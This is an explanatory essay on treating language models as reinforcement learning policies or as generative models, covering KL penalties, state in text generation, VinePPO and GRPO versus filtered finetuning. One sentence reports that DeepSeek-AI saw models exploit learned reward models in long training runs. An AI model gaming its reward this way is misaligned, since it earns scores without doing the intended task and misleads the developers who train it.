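# Language models as reinforcement learning policies or as generative models

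## What does it mean to call a language model a policy or a generative model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, then finetune it, which means training it further so that it follows instructions, for example, or solves mathematics problems. Much of this finetuning uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and changes its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Researchers therefore now routinely call a language model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and judge it by the reward it earns. An older description calls it a *generative model*, meaning a probability distribution over texts, which researchers judge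 by how well it matches some distribution of interest. Both descriptions are true of the same network, but they set different standards for training it well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that finetuning research had wrongly adopted the policy view.

### One network, two readings

Language models are much older than their finetuning by reward. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to experiments that Claude Shannon published in 1951, in which he estimated how well one can predict the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. A modern model does this with tokens, and its next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. Write x for the prompt and y for the *output*, the complete text that the model generates, with tokens y₁ to yₙ.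 The chain rule of probability then gives

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the *prefix*, that is, the prompt together with the tokens generated so far.

In a toy example, a user asks for a city to visit. The *base model*, written π₀, is the model before the finetuning in question. It has only four possible answers, each two words long, and each word is one token. A rater who likes less obvious suggestions has given each answer a reward.

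| Output | Probability of first word | Probability of second word, given the first | Probability of the output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Paris | 0.7 | 4/7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Visit Rome | 0.7 | 3/7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Try Oslo | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Try Quito | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 2 |

The fourth column shows the model as a distribution over outputs. If we sample a thousand answers, about four hundred will be "Visit Paris". The second and third columns show it as a rule for choosing the next token. It begins with "Visit" seven times in ten, and after "Visit" it continues with "Paris" four times in seven. The network is the same in both cases. Xiao and Zhu define a policy in reinforcement learning as the probability of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far, which is the same expression they used two chapters earlier for plain language modelling.

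### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose someone is cycling home across a city. The *state* is the information about her situation that determines which rewards and next states each choice can bring, such as the junction she has reached and the traffic there. An *action* is a turn. The *transition* is the move to the next junction, which may involve chance because a road can turn out to be shut. The *reward* for each stretch might be minus the number of minutes it takes. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose a turn at each junction, and it may include some randomness. The whole arrangement is a *Markov decision process* if the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of how she got to the junction. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, sometimes with later rewards discounted, and reinforcement learning looks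 for the policy with the highest expected return.

A *contextual bandit* is the simplified case with a single decision. Leaving the office, the same commuter checks the weather, chooses the bus or the bicycle, and gets home after some number of minutes. The weather is the context. Her choice doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so she doesn't need to plan ahead, only to learn which choice works best in each kind of weather.

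Text generation can be formulated as a reinforcement learning problem in two ways. In the *token-level formulation*, each token is an action and each prefix is a state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this formulation and notes that, unusually, its transitions are deterministic. The next state is the old prefix with the chosen token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is typically zero until the output is complete, and there is usually no discount. In the *sequence-level formulation*, the whole output is one action in response to the prompt, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The city request is two successive decisions in the first formulation and one choice among four answers in the second. The expected reward is the same in both: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 =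 0.7. Korbak and colleagues deny that text has a state in any useful sense, a claim that needs separate treatment.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The argument also needs a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average of −log p over the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero. The base model's four answers have an entropy of 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.28 nats. The maximum for four answers is 1.39 nats, when all are equally likely, so the base model's probabilities are fairly evenly spread.

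The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. KL(p, q) is the average under p of log(p/q). It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Let p be the fair coin and q the coin that favours heads:

KL(p, q) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

KL(q, p) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

The two numbers differ because KL(p, q) averages over outcomes drawn from p, while KL(q, p) averages over outcomes drawn from q. If q gives zero probability to something that p sometimes produces, KL(p, q) is infinite, but KL(q, p) can stay small.

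Finetuning usually uses KL(π_θ, π₀), where π_θ is the model being trained and θ are its adjustable parameters. This measures how much more probable, on average, the trained model makes its own outputs than the base model did. If finetuning made the four city answers equally likely, the KL would be 0.12 nats and the new model's expected reward would be 1.

### What each stage of training optimises

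Pretraining maximises the log-probability that the model gives to each token of the corpus, given the tokens before it, summed over all the texts. It uses no reward. If 40% of the corpus's answers to some question were "Visit Paris", the best-scoring model would give that answer a probability of 0.4. Korbak and colleagues point out that supervised training of this kind amounts to minimising a KL divergence, KL(data, π_θ). This is because the divergence is the average log-probability of the data under the data's own distribution minus the average log-probability under the model, and training can change only the second term. Finetuning on example answers uses the same objective but usually counts only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt.

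Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model produce outputs and then scores them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a recipe in three steps. The team first finetuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the team fitted a *reward model* to the rankings: a second network that turns a prompt and an output into one number r(x, y), such that the difference between two outputs' numbers gives the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. In the last step an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to increase

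E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ, π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's own outputs, π₀ is the model after the first step, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀. The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, which the team added to keep the model from over-optimising the reward model, since the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. The paper calls the set-up a "bandit environment", in which each episode ends after one prompt, one response and one reward. The team applied the penalty at each token, but these penalties add up to the penalty for the whole output, because the chain rule turns the output's log-ratio into a sum of log-ratios for its tokens. The version that the paper names InstructGPT had a further term in its objective, the log-probability of pretraining text, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. The objective therefore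 combined the standard for a policy, reward, with the standard for a generative model, the probability of text. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so the expected reward is ten times the chance of a correct answer. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported much larger gains.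 Its R1-Zero model produced 16 outputs for each question, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more probable. Rewards came from matching final answers, running code against test cases and checking the format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty probably limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed overall.

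RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from, and a single pipeline can use both. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness when training the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage. Both methods differ more from pretraining than from each other. Pretraining averages over texts that other people wrote, so a model is penalized heavily for assigning near-zero probability to a text in the corpus. Reinforcement learning averages over outputs that the model itself samples, so an answer it never gives has no effect on the average.

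### The dispute

Korbak and colleagues object that the reinforcement learning objective "treats the LM as a policy, not as a generative model". A policy should choose the best action, while a generative model should cover a range of outputs in the right proportions. They argue that finetuning on reward alone becomes a search for the single best-scoring text and, if pursued far enough, leads to *distribution collapse*, where the model's probability concentrates on a few outputs. They would prefer developers to first specify a *target distribution*, the distribution over outputs that training is meant to reach, and then move the model towards it. They work with complete texts, setting aside for simplicity the fact that most models generate token by token, so the sequence-level formulation is the natural one for their argument.

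The case for describing a language model as a policy starts with the feedback developers have. Yang and colleagues observe that this feedback often arrives late and as a single signal, such as a mark for the final answer, a preference between two whole responses, or a pass or fail from a set of code tests. Developers then have to work out which sequences of tokens lead to high reward and which tokens along the way deserve the credit, and reinforcement learning was developed to address these problems. A target distribution specifies what the finished model should look like, but it doesn't by itself provide a way to find good outputs that the model seldom produces.

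The two camps sometimes agree about the mathematics. When the training objective includes a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes it is equal to a particular target distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves this in its appendix, credits the discussion to Korbak and colleagues, and notes that the result was already known from earlier work that treats control as inference.

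The remaining disagreement is about what we should want from a model, and the city request illustrates it. The base model is a poor policy for this request because its average reward is 0.7 when 2 is possible, and its most likely answer gets no reward. To judge it as a generative model, we first need to specify how often it should suggest each city. On this view, a low reward for "Visit Paris" is a reason to suggest Paris less often, but not necessarily to stop suggesting it.

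## Does text generation have a state?

Korbak and colleagues argue against the policy view partly by remarking that "we don't have a notion of state for LMs". Most papers on reinforcement learning for language models define the state as the prefix. The two sides agree about how a model generates text but disagree about what something must do to count as a state, and the answer affects which training methods are worth trying on text.

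### Two formulations with one gradient

The token-level formulation treats each token as an action, and the sequence-level formulation treats the whole output as a single action. The model picks token yₜ given the prefix sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and R(x, y) is the score of the complete output. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns that score to the special token that ends the output. Researchers move between the two formulations quite freely. In *CPGD*, for example, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) derive a training algorithm for whole outputs and then implement it token by token.

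They can do this because the two formulations have the same policy gradient. Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change the parameters θ in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For whole outputs that direction is

∇E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. The probability of an output is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

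∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ)

Putting the sum into the first equation gives E[Σₜ R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ)]. This is also the policy gradient of the token-level problem, where each token's term is weighted by the total reward from that token onward. That total is R(x, y) for every token, because the only reward comes at the last token.

We can check this with the city request. If training raises the log-odds of starting with "Try" by a small amount d, the log-probability of each "Try" answer rises by 0.7d and that of each "Visit" answer falls by 0.3d. Weighting each change by the answer's probability and reward and adding the results gives 0 − 0.09d + 0.14d + 0.14d = 0.19d. We can also calculate the gain by tokens. The expected reward is 4/3 after "Try" and 3/7 after "Visit", and the change moves 0.21d of probability from "Visit" to "Try", so the gain is 0.21d × (4/3 − 3/7), which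 is again 0.19d. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training agents over several turns, constructs a similar equivalence between choosing whole utterances and choosing tokens.

The two formulations give the same gradient when averaged over many samples. But a training step uses a limited number of samples, and the token-level formulation offers a way to get a better estimate from them. The *value* of a prefix is the expected reward when the model continues from there, and the *advantage* of a token is the change in value when the model adds it. Weighting each token by its advantage instead of the full reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make the estimate much less noisy.

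Suppose the model samples "Try Oslo", which receives a reward of 1. A sequence-level method compares this with the average reward of 0.7 and credits each token with +0.3. With prefix values, "Try" gets +0.63 because it raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 1.33, and "Oslo" gets −0.33 because it lowers it to 1. The credits still add up to 0.3, but now a single sample is enough to show that "Try" was a good start and "Oslo" the worse way to finish it. The sequence-level method would also need a sample of "Try Quito" to show this. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats PPO with a learned value network as the standard token-level method. It places two algorithms nearer the sequence-level view: GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used for R1, and RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average for other outputs to the same prompt.

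### What a state does elsewhere

The cyclist from the previous section can reach the same junction by several roads, and what she has learned about getting home from there is useful whichever road she took. Traffic varies, so she can't be sure what a turn will lead to and has to learn this by riding. Similarly, in ordinary reinforcement learning, different histories can lead to the same state, an estimate of that state's value can be reused for all of them, and the next transition may be random or unknown.

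In chess, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. White can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the other way round. If Black makes the same replies, the board ends up the same, and any analysis of the position applies to both games. Text prefixes instead form a tree, in which paths branch but never join, because each prefix is the full history of tokens so far. "Oslo or Rome" and "Rome or Oslo" would be much the same advice to a traveller, but they are different prefixes, and no later token can make them the same.

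Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested how much the joining of paths matters with a toy combination lock. The lock has ten positions in a row and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the player forward and the wrong one sends the player back to the start. They trained two small neural networks on the same lock with the same rewards, varying only the description of the situation. One network received the current position as input, and the other received the list of earlier actions. The network with the position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the one with the list had not reached the end after 800,000. This isn't very surprising, since there are only ten positions, while the number of possible lists doubles with every action.

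### Three meanings of "no state"

Someone who denies that text generation has a state could mean that the state is only a record of past actions, that there are no dynamics to learn, or that the objective scores only whole outputs. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

In single-turn generation, the state is only a record of the prompt and the tokens the model has chosen so far. It is still a state in the technical sense. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Markovian Thinker* that the prefix satisfies the Markov property, since the future depends only on the current prefix, but that its size has no bound. In fairness to the critics, I would put little weight on the fact that the prefix satisfies the Markov property.

 

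Any process satisfies the Markov property if its state contains its whole history, so passing this test costs nothing.

Text generation also has no dynamics to learn, because its transitions are deterministic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) compares common reinforcement learning tasks and lists the transitions as unknown for Atari games, StarCraft and robotics, but as known for language models and board games. Chess still has states, which are its positions, even though its transitions are known. A player can know the rules of chess without knowing which positions are winning, just as someone can know how each token extends a prefix without knowing which prefixes lead to a high reward.

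The objective usually scores only whole outputs, but this depends on the choice of reward. Developers can also reward individual steps or tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a technique that uses a reward model's attention weights to spread its single score over the tokens. Without discounting, such rewards still add up to a score for the complete text, because the complete text determines every prefix. A single-turn objective can therefore always take the sequence-level form. The same is true of chess, where the record of a game determines every position.

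| | Can different histories reach one state? | Are the transitions known? | When does the reward come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling home | Yes | No | On every stretch |
| Chess | Yes | Yes, apart from the opponent's choices | At the end |
| Single-turn text generation | No | Yes | Usually at the end |

Korbak and colleagues infer from the missing state that maximising reward reduces to a search for the one text with the highest reward. This conclusion actually follows from the lack of any randomness outside the model, rather than from the missing state. A cyclist who always makes the same choice at the same junction will still have varied journeys because the traffic varies, but a language model that always picks the same token after the same prefix will give the same output to a prompt every time. This would be just as true if different prefixes could lead to the same state, as different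 sequences of moves can in a solo puzzle. So the conclusion holds (leaving aside ties for the highest reward) even if the prefix counts as a state.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The best output depends on the prompt, so Liu and colleagues define the prompt as the state even when the whole output is one action. Korbak and colleagues leave prompts out of their formulas and discuss them only in a footnote. The remark is easier to defend if it means that text generation has no state apart from the text.

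### Restarting from any prefix

*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that because the transitions are deterministic, the problem reduces to a bandit and there is no need to model partial outputs. In *ShiQ* (2025), Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues take the opposite view under the heading "LLMs are MDPs" (Markov decision processes). They train the model with Bellman equations, which relate the value of a prefix to the values of the prefixes one token longer.

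The token-level formulation can make learning inefficient when the reward comes only at the end. Each update carries information about the reward back by a single token, so an output of 500 tokens would need about 500 updates before the reward had any effect on the first token. Clavier and colleagues changed their method to spread the reward over many steps at once.

Because the transitions are known, a text can also be restarted from the middle by feeding the prefix back into the model. Most environments don't allow this. For example, nobody can put a cyclist back at a junction with exactly the same traffic to try again. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) restarts texts this way to estimate the values of prefixes directly, without training a second network to predict them.

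Their method works on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model generates a solution, and the method divides it into reasoning steps. From the start of each step, the model generates nine new continuations, and the share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value at that point. If three of nine succeed from the start of a step and six of nine succeed from its end, the step has an advantage of 6/9 − 3/9, or about +0.33, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The method uses the extra continuations only to estimate values. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO, with the settings the team had tuned for PPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of better value estimates.

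The team tested two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on the GSM8K school problems and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning, and its lead was wider on MATH. Generating the continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO needed nine times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy with the small model and 2.8 times fewer with the large one, so it took about a third of the time PPO did with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

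These are small models by current standards, and the experiments cover only mathematics with checkable answers. Still, the results counter the argument that partial outputs aren't worth modelling. The sequence-level and token-level gradients agree on average, but the quality of the estimate matters when samples are limited, and using prefixes gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

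### Can different prefixes share what the model learns?

Defenders of treating the prefix as a state can also argue that different histories don't need to lead to exactly the same state. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so what it learns about one prefix should carry over to others like it. Language models would be useless if this didn't happen at all, since almost every long prefix they are given is new.

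The evidence is less encouraging for the values of prefixes. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of PPO's value network with a more exact estimate, which they got by sampling 256 continuations from each prefix. By the end of training, about 65% of the network's predictions for DeepSeekMath were within 0.05 of this estimate, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO throughout training. For most of the run, the network was little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Yet the value networks looked well trained on explained variance, a standard measure.

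The network's errors also grew as solutions went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble ones the network has trained on and later steps are more varied. One would expect this from a tree, where prefixes near the root recur often and those further out are nearly always new.

Yuan and Xie tested the effect of merging histories on real language models. They finetuned Qwen3-4B to solve puzzles one move at a time. One version received the starting board and the list of moves so far, and another received only the current board. They trained both with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and a reward for solving the puzzle. A third version received the current board and all the earlier boards and moves.

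| Puzzle | Moves only | Boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki (placing numbers under inequality signs) | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

The figures are average success rates on puzzles of the same difficulty as those in training. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the improvement came from including the board, but removing the history helped further, even though the third version had strictly more information than the one with only the current board. Yuan and Xie suggest that the extra history makes the model more likely to learn spurious patterns. They also found that the choice of description mattered much less with supervised finetuning alone, so the advantage seems to come mainly from reinforcement learning.

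A large caveat is that Yuan and Xie did not let the models write out any reasoning before a move, because models that did so often predicted future boards. A model that writes down the board has put a useful state into its own prefix. The results therefore show how poorly a bare list of moves describes a puzzle, and they are weaker evidence about models that can keep notes. Most writing also has no obvious equivalent of the board. Nobody knows how to summarise half an essay so that the summary contains everything relevant to finishing it well.

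### Hidden states and internal activations

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes text generation as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only observations that depend on the state. For a language model, the observation is the sequence of tokens so far. The paper's definition doesn't specify what the hidden part of the state contains, but the user's wishes are a natural candidate. For example, a user who asks for a city suggestion might hate cold weather, which would make Oslo a bad answer.

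This seems to supply the state that the critics find missing, but it makes little difference within a single answer. The model gets no new information about the traveller while it writes, because the only new tokens are its own. If we average the reward over all the travellers who might have sent the same prompt, the result depends only on the prompt and the output, so the prefix is again a sufficient state. Lambert and Calandra treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, since no further actions follow the answer, and note that it lacks an environment of the usual kind. A hidden state matters once a user replies or a tool returns a result partway through.

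Another candidate is the network's internal activations. As a transformer (the standard design for language models) generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. This store changes at every step and affects the next token, so it is a state in the everyday computing sense. But the network can rebuild it from the prefix. If someone deletes the store and runs the prefix through the network again, the next-token probabilities are the same, apart from rounding. The activations add no information to the prefix, and they are part of the policy's computation rather than the situation it responds to.

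The network's activations could still serve partly as a state. If two prefixes should be continued in the same way, the network might produce similar activations for both, even though the texts differ. Yuan and Xie describe their moves-only models as having to reconstruct the board in this way, and the scores on Sokoban and Futoshiki suggest that the models mostly failed.

Aghajohari and colleagues instead made the text behave more like an ordinary state. Their method, Delethink, has a model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system deletes everything except the question, a short piece of the opening and the last half-chunk of text. It also clears the stored activations and recomputes them from the remaining text. Two lines of reasoning that leave the same text are then in the same state, even if the deleted parts differed, so the tree of states becomes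 a graph. Training rewards the model for correct answers, and the model has to learn to write down whatever it will need later.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to reason for up to 24,000 tokens matched or beat one that kept its full reasoning in context. Even before such training, models from the same family recovered most of their usual performance with their reasoning cut into chunks. At least for these mathematics problems, most of a long prefix seems unnecessary for continuing it.

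## Is training without a separate state still reinforcement learning?

If a prefix only records the model's own choices, reinforcement learning may offer little beyond simpler kinds of training. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues this about GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used for R1. According to the paper, researchers describe text generation as a Markov decision process but simplify it so heavily that GRPO reduces to supervised finetuning on the model's own answers, sorted into right and wrong.

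### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that needs fewer training resources. PPO's value network, or critic, can be as large as the language model. GRPO drops the critic and compares answers to the same question with one another.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round, the algorithm stores a copy of the current model, π_old, and samples a group of G answers to a question from it. A checker gives each answer a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then standardises the rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

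Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token in answer i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β KL(π_θ, π₀)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of its t-th token under the model being trained divided by its probability under π_old. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range.

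Suppose the model gives four answers to a question and two are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token | Length in tokens | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
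| D | 0 | −1 | 400 | −0.0025 |

Answer D might contain 390 tokens of sound reasoning and then a mistake in the last line. GRPO lowers the probability of all 400 tokens, with equal weight on each.

Clipping limits how far one round can move the model. Suppose ε is 0.2 and π_old gave a token a probability of 0.5. The objective stops growing once the new probability rises above 0.6 if the token belongs to a correct answer, or falls below 0.4 if it belongs to a wrong one. On the first update of a round, every ratio of new to old probability is 1, so clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same answers.

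A group in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, teaches the model nothing because every reward equals the mean.

### From GRPO to filtered finetuning

Samineni and colleagues argue from two assumptions in the usual set-up, that each state is just the sequence of past actions and that the reward comes at the end and counts equally for every token. Under these assumptions, they say, writing an answer is a single choice from a very large set of possible answers, which is a contextual bandit. They then simplify the GRPO objective until it resembles supervised finetuning.

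They start by dropping the KL penalty, citing studies that found it had little effect. This does change the objective, because clipping restrains each round but nothing then ties the model to π₀ over a whole run. Next they assume that all the ratios lie within the clipping range, which is exact for the first update of a round and approximate afterwards. The advantage can then move outside the sum over tokens. That step needs no approximation, since GRPO already gives all the tokens of an answer the same advantage. Finally, they assume a reward of 1 or 0, so all the correct answers to a question share one advantage, A₊, and all the wrong ones share another, A₋. The contribution of a single answer to the gradient is now

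(A₊/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ ∇log π_θ(yᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

if it is correct, and the same expression with A₋ if it is wrong.

Supervised finetuning also follows the gradient of the log-probability of each token in an example answer. Training on the model's own correct answers is therefore weighted supervised finetuning. Training on its wrong answers is the same, except that the sign of the update is reversed. Samineni and colleagues call the combination filtered iterative supervised finetuning, because a checker sorts the answers and the model keeps producing new ones as it changes.

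The remaining difference is that GRPO's weights depend on how many answers in the group are correct. With one correct answer in five, the correct one gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5, whereas filtered finetuning always uses +0.5 and −0.5. We can't determine from the algebra whether this matters, so the claim that the two methods are equivalent in practice depends on experiments.

### How similar are the results?

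The team trained models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine three or four two-digit numbers to reach a target. Every method sampled five answers per question. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen-2.5.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
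| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered finetuning, right and wrong answers | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Filtered finetuning, right answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered finetuning, wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

GRPO and filtered finetuning on both kinds of answer score within two points of each other on GSM8K. The scores are also close for larger models. DeepSeekMath-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters, reached 83.7% with filtered finetuning, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.9% with PPO. Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with filtered finetuning, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. The results for these two models come from training only a small set of added parameters and are reported only for GSM8K.

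The results on Countdown are less consistent. With the 1.5B model, GRPO leads by 5.5 points, and training on right answers alone falls 18 points behind. With the 0.5B model, that method scores best. The paper reports no error bars, so it's hard to know how much of this is noise. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K and tested on 500 harder problems from MATH, is another exception. GRPO lowered its score from 40.8% to 34.0%, while filtered finetuning raised it to 49.4%.

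The near-zero base scores may also be misleading. DeepSeekMath-Instruct starts at 0.07% on GSM8K in these experiments, but *DeepSeekMath* reported 82.9% for the same model before any reinforcement learning. Most of its answers probably scored zero at first because they weren't in the format the checker required. If so, training mostly taught the model to format answers it could already work out.

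*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the R1 paper's prompt template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer inside tags. After training on a suitable set of questions, the 1.5B version reached about 40% with each of several templates, however badly it had started. Any method that favours correct answers can teach a format, so similar scores on GSM8K are weak evidence that two methods are equally good at harder learning. Countdown is probably a better test of that, because scores stay well below the maximum even after training.

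The two methods compared are also more alike than the name "supervised finetuning" suggests. The filtered finetuning in these experiments kept GRPO's probability ratios and clipping, and it skipped groups of responses that were all correct or all incorrect, as the GRPO runs did. It differed mainly in having no KL penalty and using constant weights.

### REINFORCE under another name

Filtered finetuning on right and wrong answers is very close to REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient algorithms. REINFORCE weights the gradient of each sampled output's log-probability by the output's reward. Users normally subtract a *baseline* from the reward to reduce noise, which leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled output. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, the same weights Samineni and colleagues use.

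Consider a question that the model answers correctly one time in five, and a small change that raises the log-odds of a correct answer by d. The log-probability of a correct answer rises by 0.8d and that of a wrong one falls by 0.2d. We can work out the average weighted change with three baselines:

- Baseline 0.5 (right and wrong answers): 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8d + 0.8 × (−0.5) × (−0.2d) = 0.16d
- Baseline 0 (right answers only): 0.2 × 1 × 0.8d = 0.16d
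- Baseline 1 (wrong answers only): 0.8 × (−1) × (−0.2d) = 0.16d

The result also equals the increase in the chance of a correct answer, so the updates from all three kinds of filtered finetuning point, on average, in the direction that improves accuracy on the question. They differ in how noisy the estimate is. This ignores the division by length and holds exactly only for the first update of a round. Skipping groups whose answers are all right or all wrong changes how much each question counts, but not the average direction of the update for that question.

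On this view, the Countdown results have more to do with noise than with the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. When a model fails almost every time, making its wrong answers less likely gives it very little information about what to write instead, which is consistent with the score of zero for training on wrong answers alone.

Ordinary supervised finetuning uses a fixed set of examples written by someone else, and it does not use bad ones. The method in *RL in Name Only?* generates its examples from the current model, so each update changes the data for the next, and it learns from failures as well as successes. These features usually distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation. The paper itself attributes the value of GRPO to exploration by the current model and filtering by outcome. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call such a method.

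The argument also depends less on the missing state than they suggest. Suppose the cyclist from earlier earns a reward of 1 if she gets home within half an hour and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE makes every turn on her successful rides more likely and every turn on the others less likely. The traffic drops out of the gradient because her policy doesn't affect how traffic behaves after a given turn at a given junction. The same derivation would turn this into "filtered finetuning" on her own rides, even though different roads lead to the same junction and she has to learn what the traffic is like. The derivation requires every action in an episode to get the same credit, which is a design choice in GRPO. VinePPO also treats prefixes as states but gives different credit to different steps, so the derivation fails because the advantage can't be moved outside the sum.

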